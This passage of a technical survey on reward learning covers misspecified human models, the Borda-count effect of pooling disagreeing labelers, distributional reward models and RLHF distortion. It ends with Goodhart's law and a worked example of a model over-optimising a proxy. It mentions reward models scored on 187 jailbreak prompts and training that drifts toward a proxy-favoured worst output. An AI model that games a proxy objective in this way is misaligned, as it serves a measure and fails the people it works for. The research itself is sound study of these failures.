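Every human model is wrong to some degree, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. To study this, Hong and Bhatia measured the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the actions it predicts and the actions the person takes. They measured the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, which are adjustable numbers in the reward function, such as the value of a clean kitchen.

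The paper's first result is that a small error in a robot's model of a person can cause a large error in what it infers about her preferences. In the simplest example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a single parameter determines which numbers she likes. She likes low numbers if the parameter is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. A robot sees her choose 1 and infers that the parameter is near 1. But suppose that when her parameter is near 0, she greatly overestimates the value of a tiny interval around 1. Then her parameter could be near 0, and the robot's inference would be as wrong as possible. The interval can be so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly differs from the robot's model.

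Hong and Bhatia proved that a robot can infer a badly wrong reward from a person who behaves almost exactly as its model assumes. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations, they showed that such a person could exist. Her behaviour can be as close to the model as one likes, and the observed actions can be the ones she is most likely to take, yet the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its largest possible value. However, the proof has her depart from the model at exactly the actions the robot happened to record. Real human biases don't depend on what a robot records, so Hong and Bhatia are right to treat this as an unlikely worst case.

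Their second result is positive, and it depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. Take any action and plot the logarithm of its probability against the reward parameters. The condition requires that the curve bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. There is then at most one peak, and rewards explain the action steadily worse as they move away from it. In everyday terms, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Under this condition, and if the true reward is the only one that best explains her behaviour,

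average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between real and predicted behaviour

The divergence on the right side of the bound covers only situations the person gets into, so a model's errors about other situations don't increase it. Because the error on the left is squared, cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the guaranteed distance from the true reward. A more accurate model of human psychology therefore improves the guarantee, but less than proportionally.

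Not every natural policy meets the condition. In Hong and Bhatia's example on a three-by-three grid, going up is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A robot that sees someone go up could therefore infer either a low or a high value, and a small error in its model could make it switch from one to the other.

They also worked out what the bound implies for short-sighted people. A discount factor is the number, between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. If the model uses a factor of γ and the person's real factor is γ′, the divergence is at most

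2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500, which is too loose to guarantee anything useful. The formula shows that the divergence must shrink as the two factors approach each other, but measuring the errors in practice requires experiments.

Hong and Bhatia ran the first experiments on eight-by-four grids. Each grid had a goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava worth 0, and an agent that entered any of these stayed there. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The algorithm had to infer the goal's value, given that it lay between 1 and 4. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, so they took dangerous routes to the goal. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. Stronger biases led to larger errors in the inferred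 value, but the errors grew gradually, and small divergences went with small errors on all three grids.

The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's horizontal position from the pilot's flying. With simulated pilots who misjudged engine power or had not finished learning the game, the error in the inferred position again grew gradually. To test real people, the researchers collected flights from ten volunteers and trained a policy to imitate them. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers treated this policy as the true human behaviour, then had the algorithm assume models that mixed it with a near-optimal pilot in various proportions. The more human behaviour the model contained, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

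These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in two ways. The unknown reward was always a single number, so there was little chance for one mistake to mask another. In the test with volunteers, the assumed model moved straight towards the true one. Real progress in psychology is less direct, since a new model may describe one bias better and another worse.

### A guarantee that fails at once

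Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter standard. They assumed the algorithm has unlimited data and asked whether the reward it infers has the same best policies as the true one. Boltzmann rationality did quite well on this test, because it leads to the right best policies for anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. This includes a person who picks the best action 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, even though her mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula.

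A stricter version of the test requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the right order. Under this version, Boltzmann rationality tolerates errors only in β, the reliability of the person's choices. A wrong β multiplies the inferred rewards by a positive constant, which doesn't change how the policies rank. A model that assumes people always choose perfectly tolerates no errors under either version.

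None of the standard models passed either version of the test with the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics (the rules by which the environment responds to actions). But the tests were all-or-nothing, so an almost correct reward failed just as a badly wrong one did. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward, but left the question for later work.

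Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that in the worst case, a small error in the assumed model of behavior can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. They used a distance between reward functions that is 0 when two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Under the standard models, if the assumed discount factor or environment dynamics are wrong by any amount, however small, the inferred reward function isn't guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. It is unrealistic to expect the discount factor to be exactly right, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

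A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how a tiny error can matter so much. A person can go straight to her destination for a reward of 1, or take a detour that gives a reward of 0 at first and 2 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the detour is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so she prefers it. A second reward function gives 950 for starting the detour and −998 for finishing it. The detour is worth 950 − 0.95 × 998 = 1.9, as before, so someone with a discount factor of 0.95 would behave identically under either function.

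With a discount factor of 0.96, the two functions rank the routes differently. The detour is worth 1.92 under the first and 950 − 0.96 × 998 = −8.1 under the second. Suppose her real reward is the first function and her real discount factor is 0.96, but the algorithm assumes 0.95. The algorithm might settle on a function very close to the second, which fits her behaviour just as well. An assistant that then used that function with the correct discount factor to plan for her would recommend the direct route, which she likes less. A smaller error in the discount factor could lead to the same mistake if the payments were larger.

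Mistakes about dynamics have a similar effect. A person who tries to move right on a slippery grid might be equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. The average reward for trying to move right is 1 under both functions, so her behaviour on the slippery grid can't distinguish them. On a dry grid, where she always moves straight, the reward for moving right is 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

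Opposite preferences are also hard to tell apart when they are weak. Someone who very slightly prefers tidiness acts almost at random, and so does someone who very slightly prefers mess, so a tiny error in recording their behaviour could lead an algorithm to confuse the two. Skalse and Abate proved that any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness. Requiring the rewards to be large doesn't remove it, because large rewards can nearly cancel each other out, as 950 and 998 do, and leave only a weak preference.

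### Why the two answers differ

Hong and Bhatia's guarantee doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems, because its assumptions exclude cases like the detour example. In that example, some large changes to the payments don't affect the behaviour of a person whose discount factor is 0.95. If the payments are free parameters, the probability of each action stays constant as they change in this way. Strong log-concavity requires the logarithm of that probability to curve downwards in every direction, so this assumption fails, as does the assumption that a single reward best explains the behaviour. Skalse and Abate criticised both assumptions, and they called log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" that Hong and Bhatia had left mostly unexamined.

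The experiments excluded the same cases. In the grid test, only the value of the goal could vary, and only between 1 and 4, so the test could not produce anything like a reward of 950 followed by a penalty of 998. An algorithm free to assign a separate reward to every move could have found many such combinations.

The two teams also measured error differently. Squared distance between parameters can exaggerate an error or hide one. Doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way but doesn't change what the person wants. If a clean kitchen is worth 0.01 to her and the algorithm infers −0.01, the squared distance is only 0.0004, but the robot will aim for a dirty kitchen. Skalse and Abate's distance handles both cases correctly because it depends only on how the rewards rank policies, so it is the better measure for a robot that will maximise the inferred reward.

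Skalse and Abate's result covers the worst case over a set of reward functions, while Hong and Bhatia average over the data a person would typically produce. A single pair of reward functions can break Skalse and Abate's guarantee, even if no person has ever had such preferences and no algorithm would ever infer them. They acknowledge this and note that restricting the rewards can restore the guarantee. In their 2023 paper, for instance, they note that a wrong discount factor may do no harm when only one event earns any reward, because the factor then doesn't affect which policies are best. If the algorithm always picks from a restricted set of rewards, a guarantee for that set holds with the probability that the true reward belongs to it.

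This remedy depends on the few-attributes assumption. An engineer can protect the inference from errors in the model of human psychology by deciding in advance that only a few things matter, but this fails if she leaves out something that does. For a narrow task with well-understood features, such as finding a landing pad, we can reasonably expect a slightly wrong human model to cause slightly wrong behaviour. Neither set of results supports that expectation for a household robot whose reward function is a large neural network.

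Training language models on comparisons avoids part of the problem. When a labeler compares two complete answers, the usual model of her choice has no sequence of steps or discount factor that could be misspecified. But she may still be wrong about what the answers would lead to. A labeler who judges medical advice by how it reads and has false beliefs about the treatment is in much the same position as a demonstrator who misunderstands the environment's dynamics.

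### The options a person really had

A choice shows what a person prefers only relative to the other options they had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied what happens when a robot is wrong about those options. They found that some errors do no harm on average, while others lead the robot to infer the opposite of the person's actual preferences.

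Suppose the owner can leave the kitchen floor dirty, with a cleanliness of 0, or sweep it, with a cleanliness of 1. She sweeps. The robot assumes that each point of cleanliness is worth either 1 or −1 to her. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, she would sweep 73% of the time if she liked cleanliness and 27% of the time if she disliked it, so the robot correctly concludes that she probably likes it.

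Now suppose she also has a steam cleaner that is broken, but the robot believes it works and would have given a cleanliness of 3. If she liked cleanliness, the robot would expect her to use the steam cleaner most of the time and to sweep only 11% of the time. If she disliked it, the robot would expect her to leave the floor dirty most of the time and to sweep 26% of the time. Each time she sweeps, the robot therefore becomes more confident that she dislikes cleanliness. If it started with even odds, then after ten evenings of sweeping it would put the odds that she dislikes cleanliness at about 3,700 to 1.

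The robot's formula for the owner's choices was correct throughout, and the owner never made a mistake, so an engineer who looked only for biases in the owner's behaviour would find nothing wrong. The engineer would have to check which options the robot treated as available, or repair the steam cleaner and see whether the owner used it. Comparisons have an advantage here because the system presents the two options, so the options are known.

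### Whether a richer model helps

To avoid the errors that simple human models can cause, researchers have developed models that include hyperbolic discounting, attitudes to risk and false beliefs about the environment. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with many biases by altering the equation that a rational planner would use. They found that treating a person with systematic biases as noisy could be worse than ignoring her behaviour. They also found that a biased person can reveal more about her reward than a perfectly rational one, if the robot models her correctly.

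This can happen when the owner is short-sighted. Suppose she can have a biscuit at home, worth 1 to her, or walk to a bakery for a slice of cake, worth 3. The robot is given the value of the biscuit and has to infer the value of the cake. It watches her in five towns, where the bakery is between one and five steps further away than the biscuit.

If the owner doesn't discount the future, she goes to the bakery in every town, and the robot learns only that the cake is worth more than 1. If she has a discount factor of 0.7, the cake is worth 2.1 to her when it is one step further away than the biscuit, and 1.47, 1.03, 0.72 and 0.50 when it is two, three, four and five steps further. She goes to the bakery in the first three towns and eats the biscuit in the other two. A robot that knows her discount factor can infer from where she switches that the cake is worth between 2.9 and 4.2 before discounting.

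The benefit depends on having the right model. If the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.8, the same five choices imply that the cake is worth between 2.0 and 2.4, a range that excludes the true value. If it assumes that she is far-sighted but noisy, with β equal to 1, it estimates a value of only 1.4 because she chose the cake three times out of five. That robot would seldom fetch the cake, since a small inconvenience would outweigh the estimated benefit. The more detailed model with the wrong discount factor still comes closer to the true value than the noisy one, which agrees with Chan and colleagues' experimental finding that the error falls as the model improves. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also read those experiments this way, but they doubt that anyone will ever build an error-free model outside very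 narrow domains.

Researchers still have to find out which biases a person has. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn them from data. They trained a neural network to model how the person plans and used it to infer her reward. Behaviour alone isn't enough to work out both how a person plans and what her reward is, so they needed extra assumptions. In one version, the network first learned from tasks whose rewards were known. In the other, it began as a nearly rational planner and then adapted to the person's behaviour.

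Learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned much less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the gain. Shah and colleagues recommended combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases. The loss came from the planning networks of 2019, so it is weak evidence about what larger networks could do. Larger networks would still need extra assumptions, though, because that need follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Known rewards are also hardest to obtain for the tasks where reward learning would be most useful.

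Milli and Dragan (2019) showed in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that a richer model can also make things worse. A literal person just does the task, while a pedagogic person does it in a way that teaches the robot what she wants, for example by taking an exaggerated detour around a rug to show that it must stay dry. A robot that expects teaching can learn faster from a pedagogic person. But if someone is only cleaning the floor and happens to avoid the rug, the robot may wrongly infer that the rug must stay dry.

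Milli and Dragan compared the two possible mistakes. Suppose the person and the robot share the same payoff, so that both do well when the robot serves her goal. They defined the literal robot as the one that responds best to a literal person, the pedagogic person as the one who responds best to a literal robot, and the pedagogic robot as the one that responds best to a pedagogic person. Their payoffs then fall into a fixed order:

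1. A literal person with a pedagogic robot does no better than a literal person with a literal robot, because the literal robot is the best response to her.
2. A literal person with a literal robot does no better than a pedagogic person with a literal robot, because the pedagogic person is the best response to that robot.
3. A pedagogic person with a literal robot does no better than a pedagogic person with a pedagogic robot, because the pedagogic robot is the best response to her.

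A robot can misjudge a person by assuming that a literal person is pedagogic or that a pedagogic person is literal. The first mistake provably never gives a better result than the second. The literal model is therefore the safer assumption when an engineer doesn't know which kind of person the robot will meet, although the pedagogic model gives the best result when it is correct. Experiments with human data supported the proof and suggested that the pedagogic assumption is fragile.

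The argument works because the pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal person would. Most biases are not adaptations to the robot, so the argument doesn't cover them. Alice doesn't procrastinate to help an algorithm understand her, and the simpler model of her behaviour led to the false conclusion that she didn't care about her paper.

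## What happens when one reward is fitted to people who disagree?

A reward model can misrepresent people even if each of them always chooses what they prefer. Some disagreements among the labelers Ouyang and colleagues hired probably came from mistakes, but others may have reflected different tastes. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's choices treats both as noise.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a person's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. The labeler's identity is the obvious example. The labeler's instructions are another, if one team was told to look for helpful answers and another for harmless ones. Even carelessness fits the definition, since a lapse of attention changes the answer but isn't recorded in the data.

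They proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks the options exactly by Borda count, provided that the comparisons are unlimited and cover random pairs, and that the model can give each option any score. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another option when a randomly chosen person compares the two. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower.

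The theorem follows from how the reward is fitted. Training adjusts each option's score until its predicted number of wins matches its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the option that wins more often must end up with the higher score. The calculation does not include how much people care about each win.

### A minority with more at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that uses customer feedback to train an assistant for college applicants. In some comparisons, customers choose between an answer that mentions the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, and one that doesn't. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else.

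Suppose that 80% of customers lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 20. The average customer gains 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. But if each customer picks the answer that is better for them, the answer without the information wins 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit gives that answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, and an assistant trained on that reward leaves the grant out.

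The data would be the same if the low-income students gained 2,000 instead of 20. An engineer who tested the reward model on new comparisons would find nothing wrong, because the model gives an 80% probability to a choice that customers make 80% of the time.

Mistakes can indicate how strong a preference is, because people make fewer of them when more is at stake. If each customer follows the Boltzmann formula with β equal to 1, the answer with the aid information wins about 42% of comparisons, so the reward model still ranks it second. If β is 0.1, customers choose less reliably. High-income customers choose almost at random, while low-income customers still choose the information 88% of the time. That answer then wins 56% of comparisons and ranks first, so the company gets a better assistant than it would from more reliable customers.

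### How a third answer changes the ranking

With two options, the Borda count follows the majority. With three, it can overrule one. The example that Siththaranjan and colleagues used to prove this amounts to three groups of people who assign these utilities to three answers:

| Share of people | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
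| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 65% | 25% |

Answer A has the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But B beats C 90% of the time, which raises B's average win rate to 65%, compared with 60% for A, so the reward model ranks B first.

If nobody had compared anything with C, the reward model would have ranked A first. Adding near-copies of C would widen B's lead, since B would beat each copy 90% of the time and A would beat each only 60% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this vulnerability to clones among the flaws that alignment methods inherit from voting. An engineer can test for the problem by removing the weakest answers from the data, refitting the reward model and checking whether the order of the best answers changes.

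An engineer could also use a different voting rule, such as Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat by a majority and so would pick A. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a system can follow this rule if it first learns to predict the share of people who prefer each option in a pair. But the rule would not help the low-income students, because they are outvoted in the only comparison that matters to them.

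### When comparisons reveal the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling does rank options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent from one option to the next and have the same distribution for every option, apart from some unusual distributions. For example, if the company compares essay tips and customers' opinions of each tip scatter around its average in the same bell-shaped way, the tips that are better on average will win more often. The grant example doesn't meet the same-distribution condition, because people differ enormously in how much they value including the information, while leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone.

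Comparisons alone can't tell an engineer whether the average is positive. Imagine two cities where leaving the information out is again worth 0 to everyone. In the first, half the customers gain 3 from seeing it and half lose 1, so the average gain is 1. In the second, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so the average loss is 1. In both cities half the customers prefer to see the information, so it wins half its comparisons. Any fixed algorithm must therefore give both cities the same ranking, and that ranking will be wrong in at least one of them however much data the algorithm has.

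Numerical ratings could show how strongly people feel. If people could report their utilities, a model fitted by least squares would converge on the average. But utility scales are arbitrary, so someone has to decide how one student's 20 compares with another's 1. That is easy when one student needs the money for college and the other is slightly bored, but harder when both say they feel strongly.

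The Borda count avoids this problem. It is equivalent to replacing each person's utilities with percentile ranks among the options and averaging the ranks, so nobody gains influence by having more extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this can be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Equal influence seems reasonable for choosing a writing style, but much less so when a few people suffer most of the harm from a bad answer.

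### Why labelers might misreport

Labelers who want to influence a reward model have the same reasons to lie as voters under the Borda count. In the example with three answers, the largest group wants A but gets B. If some of its members, slightly more than 10% of all labelers, claim to prefer C to B, then B's average win rate falls below 60% and A comes first. Everyone in the largest group then gets an answer she values at 10 instead of 3. The lies would be hard to detect, because another 10% of labelers sincerely prefer C to B.

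Only people who care how the finished system behaves have this incentive to misreport. A contractor paid for each comparison probably doesn't care, but a customer or a campaign group might. Siththaranjan and colleagues took the result from voting theory and did not test whether labelers misreport.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive to lie about one's preferences. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which the system follows the preferences of one person drawn at random. That person has no reason to lie, and nobody else's report has any effect. But the draw may pick someone whose preferences almost nobody shares.

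### Predicting a range of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. They built two versions. The mean-and-variance version describes each answer by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and predicts that

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

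where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, it wins only 59%. The categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced utilities, so it can represent two opposed camps that a single bell curve would blur together.

A mediocre answer usually beats bad answers and loses to good ones. An answer that divides people wins about half its comparisons with both. The model can therefore distinguish the two by giving the divisive answer a wider range. To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in utility that the answers themselves explain:

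r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within each answer)

A value near 1 means that hidden context matters little.

The first test of the method used simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss made the utility either twice the number or zero, so the average utility still equalled the number. Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count, which ranks option 0.9 the same as option 0.4. The distributional versions estimated wide ranges of utility for the options affected by the coin toss.

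The main experiment used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Labelers had compared half the answer pairs for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. The objective could often be guessed from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same objective as the original labelers, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

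The researchers then fine-tuned reward models from Llama-2-7B, a small language model, and tested them on 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each jailbreak came with one safe and one harmful answer. The researchers also measured how often the models agreed with human judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
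|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse versions scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted rewards instead of the mean. A helpful but harmful answer scored poorly on this measure because its labels conflicted.

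The method detected the mixed objectives. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. In the categorical version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because an r² of 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and a single objective in the other, an engineer would need a baseline from cleaner data to interpret it. An engineer also couldn't tell from a low r² alone whether the labelers had different instructions, had different values or were concentrating poorly. And the researchers had deliberately created a strong conflict, so a milder one might be harder to detect.

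The evidence for repair is weaker. Predicting a range did not by itself make the reward model safer. The categorical version scored the harmful answer higher on 60 of the 187 prompts, compared with 47 for the standard model. The number fell to 25 only when the researchers used the bottom of the range. They scored fixed pairs of answers and did not train a chatbot on the new reward, so the experiment doesn't show how such a chatbot would behave.

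Risk aversion worked here because the divisive answers were the ones a chatbot should avoid. In the grant example, risk aversion would do harm. Including the grant information could be worth as little as −1, while omitting it is always worth 0, so a risk-averse assistant would still omit it. An engineer who detects a disagreement therefore still has to find out what it is about before choosing a remedy.

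### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that pooling can rank options wrongly, but not how much average utility those errors can lose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by distortion, which is the best average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the trained policy may achieve only half the best possible average utility.

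They compared RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which works directly from the win rates instead of fitting a score to each response. It looks for a response, or a random mixture of responses, that no other mixture beats on average. Among the three answers in the earlier table, it would choose A.

The bounds assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows the Boltzmann formula with her own utilities but the same β. They cover one prompt at a time, with unlimited comparisons. Let

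D = (β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is close to β / 2 when β is large. The distortions are then as follows.

| Method | Policy free to change | Policy kept near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF | More than D, at most D²; at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |

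If users pick the worst possible response over the best one in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34. Nash learning delivers at least 43% of the best possible average utility, while RLHF guarantees only about 18%, even when the policy is free to change.

No method can beat D with one comparison per user, because the effect of a preference on people's choices grows less than proportionally with its strength. Suppose about 19% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. With β at 4.6, the majority's slight preference moves their choices 11 percentage points away from even odds. The minority's preference is ten times as strong but moves theirs by only 49 points. Across all users these effects cancel, so either response is equally likely to be chosen in every comparison. The special response has about 2.3 times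 the average utility of any other, but nothing in the data identifies it.

The exponential loss requires more specific conditions. Suppose 96% of users value response Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 4% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Nearly all the comparisons are between Z and either X or Y. With β still at 4.6, Y beats Z 4.9% of the time and X beats Z 4.4% of the time, so the reward model scores Y above X. This error is harmless if the chatbot can answer with Z. But if the starting model almost never produces Z and the KL penalty keeps the chatbot close to it, training will favour Y over X, even though Y's average utility is 0.04 and X's is 0.19. Nash learning would select X, which beats Y about 69% of the time.

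*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the responses people compare and those the starting model produces. Haghtalab worked on both papers. The team studied a version of RLHF that cuts off extreme rewards before training the policy, and found that without a mismatch its distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The paper's lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

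The reply makes the theory more useful for prediction, because engineers can compare the two sets of responses before training. A team whose labelers compare the starting model's own outputs faces less risk than one that reuses comparisons of another model's outputs. But even the best distortion allows large losses when β is high. Distortion also concerns the average user, so a policy with a distortion of 1 could still serve a small group very badly.

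In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then trained policies to choose which coffee to serve. For six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, they measured distortion, which compares a policy's result for a group with that of the best single mixture of coffees for that group. Higher distortion is worse. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 under Nash learning, compared with 1.12 under an untrained policy that served coffees at random. Training improved the average result for the whole population but made several groups worse off. A policy that took group membership into account lowered the worst-served group's distortion to 1.08.

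Random service did much worse in a companion test, which used a language model's ratings of six explanations of why the sky is blue. Random service had a worst-group distortion of 1.74, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning, partly because two of the explanations were wrong. Pooled feedback is good at eliminating answers that nearly everyone dislikes, but the coffee test suggests that it can hurt some people when every option appeals to someone. Neither test included standard RLHF or involved training a language model.

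### Disagreement in annotators' data

Public leaderboards pool preferences too. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous language models, and the site fits a Bradley-Terry model to their choices. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked language model could therefore have a much lower average utility than another on the list.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) tested how much the choice of annotators matters, using 10,461 comparisons of answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The crowdworkers and experts disagreed substantially about individual comparisons but ranked the six models identically. With ten models, however, disagreement of the same size would change the ranking with a probability of 0.86. An engineer who checks only whether two groups of labelers produce the same ranking can therefore miss large differences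 in what the groups want.

Researchers can do more when a dataset records who made each choice. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of each of 227 annotators in the same dataset and used those estimates in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With Llama-3-8B, the win rate on an automatic benchmark rose from 39.3% to 44.4%. This is a real improvement if the annotators who disagreed were careless. But if they were like the low-income students in the grant example, a low reliability estimate would reduce their influence further, and the benchmark would not show the harm.

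*PEBS* (2026) instead adjusts the reward model's calibration for each rater, arguing that a pooled model fits an average rater who matches no real person. Both approaches need data that many public datasets lack. *Whose Gold?* considered two other well-known datasets and could use neither. In PRISM, no two people rate the same item, so a difference between two ratings could come from the people or from the items. HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores and doesn't record who gave the individual ratings.

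## How far can failures be predicted from a simplified objective?

Misread choices, merged preferences and missing attributes all produce a proxy objective that is wrong somewhere. Before training an agent on it, an engineer would like to predict whether a failure is possible, whether it will occur, when it will start, and what form it will take. She may be able to predict some of these but not others. For example, geologists know that a certain fault will produce an earthquake and roughly what damage it will do, but not in what year it will happen.

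The best-known prediction is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is too strong if taken literally, since a chess program can pursue checkmate as hard as possible without harm. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, separates four mechanisms behind the law, two of which matter most here. First, picking the option with the highest score favours options whose scores are inflated by measurement error. Second, a measure that tracks the goal in ordinary cases can stop tracking it in extreme ones.

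### A good proxy with a bad maximum

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example of the second mechanism that is small enough to work out in full. A language model responds to a prompt with one of three outputs. The proxy is 0.6 times the output's true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, such as a confident tone.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy |
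|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On the starting model's outputs, this proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with quality and ranks about 92% of pairs of different outputs correctly. But it gives its highest score to output 3, the worst of the three.

Suppose she now trains the model with a KL penalty of strength λ. The best policy gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(proxy / λ), so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation of the proxy.

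| λ | Share of output 3 | Average proxy | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.003 | 97% | 0.639 | 0.415 |

At first, training mostly moves probability from output 2 to output 1, and quality improves. Once output 2 has almost disappeared, training can raise the proxy further only by replacing output 1 with output 3. As λ falls from 0.035 to 0.003, the average proxy rises by only 0.02, while average quality falls by 0.45. Below about λ = 0.0083, the trained model is worse than the untrained one.

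With the whole table, the engineer can make all four predictions, but in practice she wouldn't have the column for true quality. She could still calculate how often the model would give each output at every λ, because that depends only on the starting probabilities and the proxy. So a simplified objective can be enough to predict what an agent will do, but predicting that the result will be a failure takes some knowledge of what the objective leaves out.

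### Omitted attributes and a guaranteed loss

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when such a failure is certain. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. She gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes it.

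Their example is a platform that ranks posts. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the proxy is the sum of those two. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

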